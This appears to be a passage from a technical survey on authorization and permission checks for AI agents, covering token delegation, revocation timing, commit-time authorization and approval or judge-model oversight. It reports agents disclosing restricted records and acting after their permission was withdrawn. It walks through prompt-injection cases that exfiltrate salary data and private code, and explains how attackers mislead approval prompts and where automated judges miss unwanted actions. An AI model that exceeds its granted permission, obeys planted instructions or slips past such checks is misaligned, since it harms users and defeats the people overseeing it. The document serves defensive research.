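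*EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated companies. In its delegation test, a person asks one agent for information, and that agent relays the request to a specialist agent with access to restricted records. A list defines which fields the person may receive, and the specialist has a channel for asking what the person is allowed to know. Ma and colleagues ran ten models three times in each of three domains, for 90 runs.

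Restricted information reached an unauthorized person in 70 of the 90 runs. All ten models disclosed some of it, at rates from 11 to 100 percent. The specialist never used its channel to ask about the person's permissions. The relaying agent was little help as a second check, because it passed on 70 of the specialist's 73 disclosures.

In the 30 runs about personnel records, the agents never disclosed an employee's pay, but they disclosed performance ratings in 21 runs and whether an employee was on a performance plan or watch list in 21. The agents may have been judging which facts sounded confidential rather than which facts the person asking was allowed to receive. That judgment can protect salaries and still fail to protect other information the company considers equally private.

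Ma and colleagues then changed the workflow to pass the authenticated person's permissions on to the specialist. In 20 new runs, no restricted information reached an unauthorized person, and the agents still responded to the task every time. The repair test used only one model, and 20 runs are too few to rule out a modest failure rate. But the result suggests the missing permissions were a large part of the problem, since the models and the task stayed the same.

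### Preserving the requester's identity

OAuth has a standard for carrying a person's identity from one service to the next. In token exchange, RFC 8693, a program gives an authorization server the token it received and asks for a new one to use elsewhere. The new token can identify both the person and the program acting for her. With invented names, it might contain:

```json
{
  "aud": "https://payments.example/mcp",
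  "sub": "employee-27",
  "act": { "sub": "refund-agent" },
  "scope": "refunds"
}
```

The `sub` field identifies the employee, and `act` identifies the agent. A payment processor could then apply the employee's own refund limit and record which agent made the call. Token exchange is also compatible with MCP's ban on forwarding tokens, because each service receives a token issued for it that still identifies the employee.

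The exchange doesn't have to reduce what the token permits, so an authorization server could issue a token with the same broad scope to every agent in the chain. There is also no standard way to compare two arbitrary sets of authorization details, according to Lodderstedt and colleagues, so the processor's authorization server needs its own code to decide whether a refund of $40 for order 1182 falls within an earlier approval.

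Dantuluri and Sundi built a small authorization broker that does reduce permissions at each step. Whenever one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a new token that can add restrictions but not remove them. They compared the broker with a system in which all the agents share one broad bearer token, which they consider common practice.

The test covered 2,000 randomly generated delegations in an artificial environment with 8,100 possible combinations of tools and resources. With the shared token, an attacker who controlled a secondary agent could reach all 8,100. With the broker, the attacker could reach exactly the combinations in the agent's assigned task, an average of 1.5.

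This difference follows mostly from the design. A token for one or two actions permits only those actions, and a larger environment would have made the shared token look even worse. The test is still useful for checking whether an attacker can escape the restrictions. Dantuluri and Sundi tried 11 attacks on the broker, such as removing a restriction or using a token derived from a canceled one, and all failed. The broker also rejected 200,000 random or altered tokens. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds, so speed is unlikely to be a reason to leave out the check.

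The test used no live model. Dantuluri and Sundi, who work for a company that sells access control, have not released the software, which was about 160 lines of code. The test also assumed that somebody had already translated the task into the right permissions, and that translation may be the hardest part in a real company.

Their broker sits between the agents and the tools, but a service could make the same check if it could verify the tokens. Some existing token formats are meant for this. Anyone who holds a macaroon, for example, can add a restriction before passing it on, but nobody can remove one. A harness could start with a token for all refunds and restrict a copy to order 1182 before giving it to another agent. The processor would have to accept macaroons, though, and Dantuluri and Sundi point out that MCP's authorization rules have no equivalent way to reduce permissions between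 agents.

### Tokens a thief can't use

An attacker might copy a token instead of trying to control the agent. Restricting the token's audience limits where the attacker can use the copy, but a bearer token still works for anyone who presents it to a service in that audience.

A sender-constrained token works only for the program that received it. DPoP (RFC 9449) enforces this with a pair of keys. The program keeps the private key, and the authorization server ties the token to the public key. With every request, the program sends a proof signed with the private key. The service checks the signature against the public key tied to the token. An attacker who copies only the token can't produce the signature.

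DPoP would not stop the 60 refunds in the example, because the harness makes the requests and would sign all of them. The proof covers the request's method and web address but not the refund amount. DPoP also offers little protection if the attacker controls the machine that holds the private key. Dantuluri and Sundi found the equivalent weakness in their own broker, where a stolen token worked if the attacker could also present the identity of the agent it belonged to.

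MCP's authorization rules still specify an ordinary bearer token, so a thief can generally use a copy at the intended server until it expires.

### A valid token without the task behind it

Opponents of relying on the service can accept all of this and still object that the service doesn't receive the agent's task. Dissanayaka writes that OAuth "does not tell you the agent should have wanted it."

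Supporters of service checks can reply that a token can include some details of the task. A token for order 1182 and $40 omits the customer's complaint, but it contains enough information for the processor to refuse the other 59 refunds. Dantuluri and Sundi describe a more ambitious system, PAuth, which derives a precise description of the permitted work from the user's request so that a server can check whether a value was produced legitimately.

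This reply is convincing for tasks whose details are known at the start. For an agent that handles the day's complaints, the harness could request one token per complaint after ordinary code confirms that the customer placed the order. The processor would then enforce a decision that another program made using information the processor never received.

Services also have to set rules that suit many customers. A payment processor can safely block refunds larger than the customer's payment, because no honest shop needs them, but a mail provider can't block all messages to outside addresses, because most of its customers send them every day. A shop that wants to block those messages for one agent has to do it in its harness or broker, unless the provider offers a suitable token or setting.

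### One email and several possible checks

Surapani and colleagues reason through an example, without running an experiment, to show how the result depends on where the check runs. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarize the week's meetings. One invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary information to an outside address.

The system first gives the assistant permission to read that week's calendar. The assistant fetches the invitations, and the system labels their text as untrusted. The assistant then proposes to look up the salary in the company's HR system. The check blocks the lookup because the task doesn't include the HR system and the request came from untrusted text. The check also blocks the assistant's proposed email to the outside address. It records the decision, and the user can confirm the refusal or allow the action once.

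Neither refusal requires software to recognize the invitation as an attack. The check uses the limits of the task and the source of the request, so an attacker gains nothing by wording the instruction more cleverly. But this result requires a check with access to both. Surapani and colleagues consider what other checks could do about the email:

| Where the check runs | What it has to work with | What it can do |
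|---|---|---|
| Next to the model | The proposed tool and arguments | Block the call, but without knowing that the request came from the invitation unless other software reports this |
| In a wrapper around the email tool | The recipient's address | Enforce a rule against outside recipients, but not distinguish this email from one the user requested |
| In a gateway at the email service | A valid token and an outside recipient | Refuse all outside email or allow this one, unless the token carries more information |
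| In the program that coordinates the agents, with records of where data came from | The user's task, the call and the source of the request | Refuse this email and still allow a legitimate one |

The last of these checks produces the best decision but can't enforce it on every route. If a secondary agent calls the email service directly, the coordinating program may never receive the call. Surapani and colleagues conclude that only a check at the service can guarantee a refusal in that case, and they recommend using both checks.

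The gateway's difficulty in the example comes partly from the token. The user asked only for a summary of her calendar, so the assistant didn't need a token that could send email. If the token had allowed only reading the calendar, the email service could have rejected the message without any information about the invitation.

This becomes harder if the user asks the assistant to email the summary to a client outside the company, and the planted instruction asks it to include the user's salary. A detailed token could restrict the email to the client's address, but the message is going there anyway. If the assistant can also read the user's HR record, perhaps because it books her vacations, both services receive requests that the tokens allow. The HR system returns the salary, and the email service delivers it to the client.

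## Does permission given earlier still hold when the action takes effect?

At 2:00 an employee approves a $40 refund for order 1182. The agent reads the order, looks up the payment and prepares the request. At 2:03 the missing parcel turns up, and the employee withdraws her approval. At 2:04 the refund request reaches the payment processor with a valid token and the correct amount, and the processor pays. The harness checked the approval only at 2:00, when it was still valid.

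This is a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which a program checks a fact that then changes before the program acts on it. Operating systems have long had this problem with files, where an attacker swaps a file after a program checks it but before the program opens it. Agents can make the gap much longer, because they may plan, read and call other tools between the approval and the action.

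Research on this problem in agents is recent. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 66 tasks for it. Together, the paper's three countermeasures (rewriting prompts, monitoring state for changes and fusing tools) reduced the rate of such vulnerabilities in the agent's runs only from 12 to 8 percent. A review of security research on coding agents, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), found two papers in this category, both about files, web pages or other data that change after the agent reads them.

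Permission can change too, even if nobody edits a rule. Shajari describes a trading agent whose order is approved under version 41 of the agent's authority and then waits in a queue. New evidence about market conditions lowers the agent's trading limit, which creates version 42. A program that treats the queued order as already approved will still submit it, while one that compares version numbers just before submission will reject it.

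### Expiry, revocation and introspection

An authorization server can cancel a token before it expires. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the request for this and explains why the cancellation may not take effect immediately. Some tokens contain their own permissions, so a service can check them without contacting the authorization server and may keep accepting them after they are cancelled. Other tokens are only references that the service has to look up at the authorization server on each use, so it finds out about a cancellation the next time the token is used.

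The standard requires support for revoking refresh tokens, which a client uses to get new access tokens, but only recommends it for access tokens. In Microsoft's login service, Entra ID, an administrator can disable an account and revoke its refresh tokens, but an access token that an attacker already has may work for up to another 90 minutes, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026). An agent that issues a $40 refund every two seconds could make 2,700 refunds in that time, worth $108,000.

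Lane (2026), in *A Stolen Token Is Useless. A Stale One Still Works*, discusses an essay by Michał Piszczek that makes this calculation general:

```
exposure = time until the last route stops accepting the token
           × actions accepted per second
           × average irreversible harm per action
```

An agent that takes 100 actions per second can take 90,000 before a 15-minute token expires. Short expiry therefore protects much less against an agent than against a person clicking buttons, unless something also limits the agent's rate. Lane adds that a successful response to a revocation request doesn't prove that anything stopped, because the server gives the same response for a token that never existed.

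A service can also ask the authorization server whether a token is still active, using the exchange defined in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015). The service may store the answer to save time, but then a revoked token keeps working until the stored answer expires. Richer says highly sensitive services can turn off this storage and accept the extra traffic.

Microsoft instead has Entra notify services about events such as a disabled account. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* says the company first tried shorter token lifetimes, but these made its services less reliable without eliminating the risk. Notifications should arrive almost immediately but can take up to 15 minutes. Tokens under this system can last up to 28 hours instead of the usual 60 to 90 minutes, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026), so a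 service that misses a notification could accept an outdated token for much longer. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a draft standard, would let a security tool cancel all of a user's tokens with one request.

None of this helps much with the refund for order 1182. The employee withdrew her approval for one refund, but the token is still valid, and canceling it would stop the agent's other refunds. Even a fresh response from the authorization server can become outdated before the processor sends the money.

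### One current justification for the exact action

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes a rule called commit-time authorization. When a service commits an action, at least one complete and current justification must cover exactly that action. A justification has five parts, shown here with an example in which an agent changes the status of ticket 42:

| Part | What must be true at commit | Ticket 42 |
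|---|---|---|
| Grant | An approval covers this exact action and still stands | Approval 3 permits the status change |
| Premises | The facts behind the approval still hold | The ticket is still at version 7, the version the approver had |
| Dependencies | Every step that had to finish first has finished | The approval is final |
| Binding | The request matches the approved action, including its target and content | The request sets the approved status on ticket 42 |
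| Eligibility | The route the request takes is still open, for example because nobody has canceled that branch of the work | No separate condition |

In the paper's formula, `J` is a justification, `C` is the set of justifications that come with the request, and `c` is the exact action. The symbol `∧` means "and", and `∃` means "there is". With the symbols for the service's policy and current state left out, the formula is:

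```
J = (g, P, O, b, e)

Valid(J) = Shape(J) ∧ Trusted(J) ∧ Coherent(J)
           ∧ Live(g, c) ∧ Current(P) ∧ Ready(O)
           ∧ Bound(b, c) ∧ Eligible(e)

Authorized(c) = ∃ J in C such that Valid(J)
```

`Shape` means that no required part is missing. `Trusted` means that each part comes from a source authorized to attest to it, such as the approval service for the grant and the ticket service for the version number. `Coherent` means that all the parts belong to the same justification. The other five conditions correspond to the rows of the table.

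Suppose the approver withdraws approval 3 while the ticket stays at version 7. A service that checks only whether the ticket has changed will accept the request, but commit-time authorization rejects it because the approval is no longer in force. If the approval still stands but the agent sends a request for ticket 99, the binding check fails because the approval is for a different ticket, even though neither ticket has changed.

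The coherence condition prevents a less obvious mistake. Suppose the agent wants to close ticket 42, and approval 3 allowed this at version 7. A customer then reports that the fault has returned, which creates version 8. Someone gives approval 4 to close the ticket at version 8 but soon withdraws it. Nobody has withdrawn approval 3.

A service that checks each part separately could now find a live grant from approval 3 and a correct version number from approval 4, both genuine. But the person who gave approval 3 hadn't seen the customer's new report, and the person who gave approval 4 has changed their mind, so no standing approval covers closing the ticket as it is now. A service using commit-time authorization refuses to close it because each part is labeled with the justification it belongs to, and the labels don't match. If approval 4 still stood, its parts would form a complete justification,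 and the service would close the ticket even though approval 3 was out of date.

The service must make this check and change the ticket in one indivisible step, so that nothing can change in between. This is fairly easy when one database holds both the approvals and the tickets. When separate services hold them, Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a short-lived, single-use reservation for the exact action, and the ticket service uses it up as it makes the change. If the approver withdraws permission after the reservation is issued, the action can still go through until the reservation expires. In one test, a reservation issued at tick 10 of a simulated clock still worked through tick 12, although the approver had withdrawn permission at tick 11.

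### Seventeen flaws in released products

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 public security advisories about flaws that the makers of three agent products (Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code) had since fixed. In each case, the product did something that a user's or operator's approval didn't cover.

In five cases, something changed after the approval. In one, an OpenClaw user approved running a script, someone rewrote the script, and OpenClaw ran the new version. In another, an operator tightened the rules while an approved action was waiting in a queue, and OpenClaw performed the action under the old rules.

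The other 12 needed no change. Cursor displayed a command without some of its arguments, so the user approved less than Cursor ran. Claude Code let a user approve a plugin at one fixed version and then loaded whatever was newest on a branch with the same name. Running the same incomplete comparison later wouldn't have helped in these cases, because the products had to compare the whole action with the approval. So the advisories are better evidence for exact approvals than for late checks.

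The 17 advisories also don't show how common either problem is. Thirteen of them concern OpenClaw, and Santos-Grueiro decided which advisories to include and how to classify them, though the rules for inclusion were fixed before the reading began. Most of the fixes check a single fact when the product executes the action. These products run commands and open files on the user's own machine, so the program running the agent can often do the check where the action happens.

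### What agents do when permission changes

An agent could in principle notice a withdrawn approval and stop. To test this, Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks on simulated services, with instructions to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. Some agents received no signal, some received a notice, and some had a tool for looking up the current status. These are the runs in which the agent completed the task without valid permission, on services that made no check of their own:

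| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

(Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because its provider refused many of the requests under its cybersecurity rules.)

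A notice was very effective with the three strongest models. The status tool helped only if the agent used it, which GPT-5.6 Sol did after the change in 34 of its 36 runs and Sonnet did in 12. Some of the agents in the first column could not have known about the change, so their failures are weak evidence about the models. But in 14 of the 36 cases, the agent could have discovered the change with ordinary reading tools, and Sonnet still went ahead in 9 of those and Gemma in 13.

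Notices can also arrive too late. Twelve of Qwen's 15 failures after a notice happened because it had requested the preparation and the final change together, before the service could send the notice. A capable model with good notices is a useful safeguard, but it can't respond if permission is withdrawn after its last turn.

Benchmarks may also hide the problem. In three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, Santos-Grueiro revoked permission just before the agent's first change. Four of the models made the unauthorized change in every run. The benchmark's official scorer counted all 12 of these runs as full successes because it compares only the final database with the expected one.

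### Checking again just before the call

A harness could reread the approval immediately before it sends a request. Santos-Grueiro compared this with other checks in a test with separate approval and ticket services. Each result below was the same in all 15 runs:

| Check | Approval withdrawn before the recheck | Approval withdrawn just after it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Change made | Change made |
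| Ticket service checks only the ticket's version | Change made | Change made |
| Client rereads the approval and the ticket | Refused | Change made |
| Reservation for the exact action | Refused | Refused |

The reread fails only if permission is withdrawn between the reread and the commit. Santos-Grueiro arranged for that to happen every time, so the test doesn't show how often it would happen at a real company. In the refund example, a reread could shorten the gap from four minutes to perhaps 50 milliseconds. If the employee was equally likely to change her mind at any moment, this would prevent all but about one in 4,800 failures. The remaining gap matters more when requests wait in a queue after the reread or when an attacker can choose the moment of the change.

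The approval feature in LangChain, the widely used agent-building software mentioned earlier, waits for a person's decision and then executes the call without checking whether the approval or the data has changed. In 23 runs across the five models, Santos-Grueiro altered the facts during this wait, and LangChain still made all 28 changes the models had requested. In matching runs with the added checks, the system refused all 28. The models had no turn between the altering of the facts and the execution, so more careful models wouldn't have helped.

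In a broader set of 120 LangChain runs, the agents attempted 131 changes. The protected system made all 62 that had a current, exact approval and refused the other 69.

Santos-Grueiro also tested OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, on two real bugs in the Requests software library. The agent had to fix the bug, run the tests and publish the result to production. In some runs, the owner silently withdrew permission to publish after the agent had read the approval. When the publishing service checked only that the code and target were unchanged, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet published to production in all 12 of these runs. When the service also checked the approval in the same step as publication, they published to production in none of 12 runs. In 11 of those, the agent instead published to a separate test site, which its instructions named as the fallback and for which it had a valid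 approval. In the other, it stopped. The service also allowed all 12 publications that still had permission. The two smaller models rarely got as far as publishing, so their runs provide little evidence.

Santos-Grueiro's program, CommitGate, took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer to decide than a simpler program that enforced the same rule. The complete process, including the reservation and the change itself, took 47 to 57 milliseconds, which would hardly slow an agent that takes two seconds per call.

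Refusing legitimate work is a more serious problem. When a policy tied an approval to a version of the whole ticket, a change to a field the agent had never read invalidated the approval. In another LangChain case, each model requested two changes to a ticket at once, both approved at version 7. The first change created version 8, so the service refused the second. Some models then obtained a new approval and finished, but Sonnet stopped after reading the ticket again. A company can reduce these refusals by tying each approval only to the facts it depends on, if somebody can identify those facts.

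### What the guarantee assumes

Santos-Grueiro used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that, under several assumptions, a service following the rule never commits an action without a valid justification.

The guarantee requires every protected action to go through the service's check, so an older interface that changes tickets without it would break the guarantee. The parties that vouch for each part also have to be honest and careful. If the approval service attaches version 8 to an approval that someone gave at version 7, the checking service will accept a combination that the coherence condition should prevent.

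The policy must also name every fact that matters. If the shop's policy doesn't mention whether the parcel has arrived, the refund will go through even if the parcel arrived an hour ago, unless somebody withdraws the approval. A standing approval for all refunds would allow each of the 60 refunds caused by the planted message.

The tests show that a service can enforce a complete policy with little overhead, and that checking only the version of a file or ticket leaves the approval unchecked. They can't show how well people would write such policies, because Santos-Grueiro wrote the ones tested, and the services and the program that labeled the results used the same rules.

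### Different systems miss different facts

*Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about timing with a different system. In 4,403 of 10,302 program-generated cases, a change after the first check made the action invalid. A system that relied on the first check committed all 4,403 invalid actions. Checking only the action at commit let through 60.5 percent of them, and checking only the permission and state let through 39.0 percent. Checking everything together stopped all of them and allowed all 5,899 valid actions. The full check was designed to detect these kinds of invalid cases, so its perfect score is less informative than the failures of the partial checks.

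Shu also tested a reimplementation of commit-time authorization on 2,560 attacks from another project. The reimplementation committed invalid effects in 44.5 percent of them, compared with 25 percent for Shu's own system. Santos-Grueiro objects that the reimplementation used a different policy and service, and that the attacks also tested things such as where data came from and whether a program had altered it along the way.

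The attacks come from *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026), whose system stopped all of them. Zheng and Yang work for ZAST.AI and designed both the system and its tests. Their final check covers the policy, revocation and reuse of a permit, and a signed record of the request's path through earlier components. But when Santos-Grueiro ran their software, it let an approval for version 7 of a ticket take effect on version 8. It did refuse a permit whose original approval had been withdrawn. A reservation in Santos-Grueiro's system can miss such a withdrawal until the reservation expires. These results show which facts each policy covers more than which system is safest overall, and they suggest that the hardest assumption to satisfy is that the policy is complete.

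### Conditional writes in existing services

Many services already support part of this. In HTTP, a client can request a change with an `If-Match` condition that gives the version of the record it last read, and the service makes the change only if that version is still current. A payment processor could use such a condition to refuse a refund if the order had changed. The condition doesn't cover the employee's approval, which is usually recorded in the shop's systems.

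*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) uses these existing features. Its gateway checks the permission, records that it is about to submit the request, and relies on the service to enforce a version or lock where the permission depends on data that may change. If the user revokes permission before the gateway records this, the gateway doesn't submit the request. If the user revokes it later, the request may still take effect. *AID-Guard* also describes a way to avoid this gap by handling the permission and the action in one database transaction, but a shop and an outside payment processor would rarely share a database.

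All 210 trials with the payment company Stripe had the predicted results. However, in the strictest setting, which accepts only actions the user has approved exactly, the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed was 35.4 to 43.8 percentage points lower. This is a serious drawback for agents that discover their steps as they work.

Git, the version-control system, came closer to the full rule in the OpenHands test. Santos-Grueiro stored the permission to publish in the same repository as the code, so Git could check both in one step. A service could offer a similar check by storing its customers' approvals next to the records they cover.

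### When an earlier check is good enough

Advocates of checking at the service have the better argument about timing. A harness or broker can shorten the gap between the check and the action, but when another company performs the action, only that company's service can check permission in the same step. The service still relies on the harness or broker for facts such as whether the employee has withdrawn her approval, so it needs a reservation or a similarly precise token from them.

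The source of an argument doesn't change over time. If an order number came from a stranger's email, that will still be true when the refund reaches the processor. Source tracking in the harness, as in CaMeL or PACT, can therefore run early, as long as nothing alters the arguments afterward. But the state of an order or an approval can change at any time, so for irreversible actions such as large payments and permanent deletions, it should be checked when the action commits.

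For actions that people can undo, a recheck just before the call is probably enough. If an agent labels a support ticket moments after someone withdraws its permission, an employee can remove the label. A service can also make a dangerous action easier to undo by delaying it. Railway's 48-hour wait before deletion gives a customer time to cancel a request that passed an outdated check.

The harness or broker has to stop a request that would disclose information without permission before the request leaves. An outside website that refuses the request has already received the information, and Santos-Grueiro's guarantee doesn't cover information disclosed this way.

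## Can the check tell what the user meant to allow?

Suppose an employee tells the shop's agent, "Please sort out the missing parcel for order 1182." The agent could refund the $40, send a replacement or offer store credit, and she hasn't said which of these she would accept. Even a check that runs at the right moment, with current information about the order, needs a rule for telling which calls she would accept, and her request doesn't provide one.

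To check what the user meant to allow, a system can ask a person to approve each call, have a second model judge whether each call fits the request, or derive a set of permissions from the request before the agent starts. Any of these methods can let through an action the user didn't want (a miss) or block one the user did want (a false alarm). A stricter check usually has fewer misses but more false alarms.

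### Asking a person

OpenAI's API pauses remote MCP calls by default and returns an `mcp_approval_request` item. The application reviews the tool and its arguments, then sends a new request with an `mcp_approval_response` that includes the first item's ID. According to OpenAI, each approval covers one tool call. Developers can use the `require_approval` field to skip approvals for particular tools or a whole server.

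The answer comes from the application, so it doesn't prove that a person read anything. A developer might show the employee every refund, or might write a line of code that approves them all.

Coding agents usually ask the user directly what to allow. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares 15 agent systems, most of which ask before every command or every call to an outside service. Some, including OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot's agent mode, ask only when an operation would cross a sandbox boundary. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026).

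Users accept nearly all of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports an acceptance rate of 93 percent, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 percent for August. Most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too, so these rates don't prove that people are careless. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude proposes. But rejecting a plan may often be a way of asking for a better one, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

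Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers doing coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing dangerous. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after more than 50 prompts.

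The testers weren't protecting their own files, so they had less reason to be careful. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been clicking faster from the start, in which case fatigue explains less of the decline than it seems to. And Anthropic published the results to support replacing the prompts. Even so, people would have to be several times as attentive on their own projects to catch most dangerous commands.

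Suppose the employee has to approve the 60 refunds from the earlier example one at a time, and has an independent 5 percent chance of catching each of the 59 unwanted ones. On average, about 18 unwanted refunds, worth about $720, would go through before she caught one and stopped the agent. Her chance of catching each one might well be lower, because a $40 refund looks less alarming than the commands in the experiment.

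Frequent prompts also lead people to remove the check. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of Claude Code users have either bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts turned off.

### What the person reads

Even an attentive person can approve the wrong thing if the approval prompt is misleading. Many coding agents write the description that the user reads. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) discusses Lies-in-the-Loop, an attack that the security company Checkmarx described in 2025. An attacker who controls the agent, perhaps through a planted instruction, gives a harmful command a harmless description or pads the prompt so that the dangerous part scrolls off the screen. The companies that received the report classified the attack as outside the threats they defend against.

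Weng's remedy comes from banking and cryptocurrency hardware wallets, where a trusted device displays a transaction before the customer signs it. A program outside the agent would describe the actual command, show the description on a screen the agent can't alter, and let only that exact command run. In Weng's example, the agent describes a command as "Apply the recommended editor settings." The program decodes the encoded text in the command and warns the user that the command downloads code from the network and runs it.

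This works less well for commands the program can't interpret. Weng built a prototype of the part that interprets commands and tested it on two public collections. One lists 1,330 ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs, for example to read protected files. The prototype warned about 405 of these and marked another 792 as impossible to inspect, so a person would have to decide. It let the remaining 10 percent through without a prompt. The other collection has 28,798 normal commands, and the prototype marked 87 percent of them as impossible to inspect.

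Both kinds of error come largely from the prototype's list of trusted programs. Every missed abuse used a program on that list, while most of the normal commands needed a prompt only because their program wasn't on it. Adding programs would reduce the prompts but allow more abuse. The 87 percent probably overstates the burden on a real user, since the collection covers more than 6,500 tools and most developers use a few of them repeatedly. The prototype also assumes that every command passes through it and that the agent can't tamper with the screen, but Weng implemented neither safeguard.

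An accurate description may not help if the agent's own explanation appears beside it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested a trusted display with a simulated approver that relies on the agent's explanation whenever it is available. The display protected this approver only when the explanation was removed. That result follows from how the approver was defined, so the test doesn't show how many people behave this way, but it does give designers a reason to leave the agent's explanation out of the approval prompt.

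### Asking a second model

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a model that checks actions. Anthropic introduced it in March 2026 and made it the default for new sessions on several plans in August. File reads, searches and edits inside the project skip this check because they either change nothing or are easy to review later. The model generally checks shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

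The judge first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the call, it reasons at length about the same information before deciding.

The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore can't persuade the judge to allow a call, and an instruction planted in a web page doesn't reach the judge directly. But the judge also can't check where a tool call's arguments came from. If an agent cancels job abc123 and the user never mentioned that name, the judge can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. A harness that tracks sources, as CaMeL does, would have a record of where the name came from.

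Anthropic tells the judge to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches," which are separate lines of work in a code repository, and the agent tried to delete branches from the shared server. Auto mode is designed to block this because the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine. A judge this strict might also block the $40 refund after "sort out the missing parcel," because the employee never mentioned money.

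Anthropic measured both kinds of error at launch:

| Test set | Error measured | Quick stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls from Anthropic employees' sessions | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Unwanted actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Unwanted actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

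The second stage removes about 95 percent of the false alarms but roughly triples the misses. A practical reason to accept this is that repeated false alarms require a person to step in. The agent receives the reason for each block and can try something else, but only until it reaches three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At the quick stage's false-alarm rate, a session would reach 20 blocks after about 235 harmless calls. With both stages, it would take about 5,000.

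The 17 percent figure comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR," referring to a proposed code change, and the judge might take this as permission to overwrite the change's history. It might also treat approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the judge's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the gains.

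Weng cites an independent test of auto mode by Ji and colleagues that supports this. It found that auto mode missed a substantial share of risky actions, especially when the limits of the user's request were unclear. The judge seems better at detecting danger than at inferring what the user meant.

The later results are better. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also tested it by adding synthetic attacks to real coding sessions. The miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic gave the judge more information about its environment, such as whether a code repository was public. But Anthropic didn't publish a new false-alarm rate with these figures, so some of the improvement could come from blocking more calls overall, including harmless ones.

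In another test, Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, tried 72 planted attacks ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. This is only weak evidence that auto mode helps, because just 0.09 percent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, which left the judge almost nothing to stop. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative about automatic review in general. Attacks succeeded 19 percent of the time when the model had full access to the computer, compared with 5.8 percent under the automatic review in OpenAI's Codex.

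*Shall We Approve?* (2026) takes the opposite approach to choosing what the judge is given. Its judging model receives the user's task, the session history (including shortened tool results), the raw command and a report of the command's effects. The system runs the command before the judge decides and keeps the result if the judge allows it. The report can reveal effects hard to predict from the command's text, but this method wouldn't suit a refund unless the payment processor offered a trial run.

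Giving a judge the session history also exposes it to planted text. The judge in *Shall We Approve?* is told to treat all of this material as evidence and not to obey anything in it, but a model can fail to do this. When Anthropic gave its judge the agent's messages and tool results, the judge did worse on the set of unwanted actions. That is some evidence for giving a judge less information, although the set was small and the two systems work differently.

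### Deriving permissions from the request

Software can also turn the request into permissions before the agent reads anything. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, which stores code in repositories. The user asks for a summary of the open issues (reported problems) in one repository. This requires two read-only tools and access to only that repository. A common type of GitHub token would give the agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access.

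The difference matters because strangers can write issues in a public repository. In a reported attack, an instruction planted in an issue led an agent to collect code from its user's private repositories and publish it. A token limited to reading the public repository would have prevented this, however the instruction was worded.

PAuth and Progent, both described earlier, also start from the user's request, and Progent's initial rules alone stopped most of the attacks on AgentDojo.

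The GitHub summary is an easy case, because the request names the repository and implies the operations. If the user next asks the agent to fix a failing build, the agent needs permission to change code and perhaps access to a second repository that nobody has mentioned. Parkinson and colleagues note that an estimate of what a task needs can be too narrow or too broad. For "sort out the missing parcel," permission only to read the order would be too narrow, while permission to refund, replace and give credit would be too broad, because the agent could give the customer all three.

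### Choosing a stronger tool than the task needs

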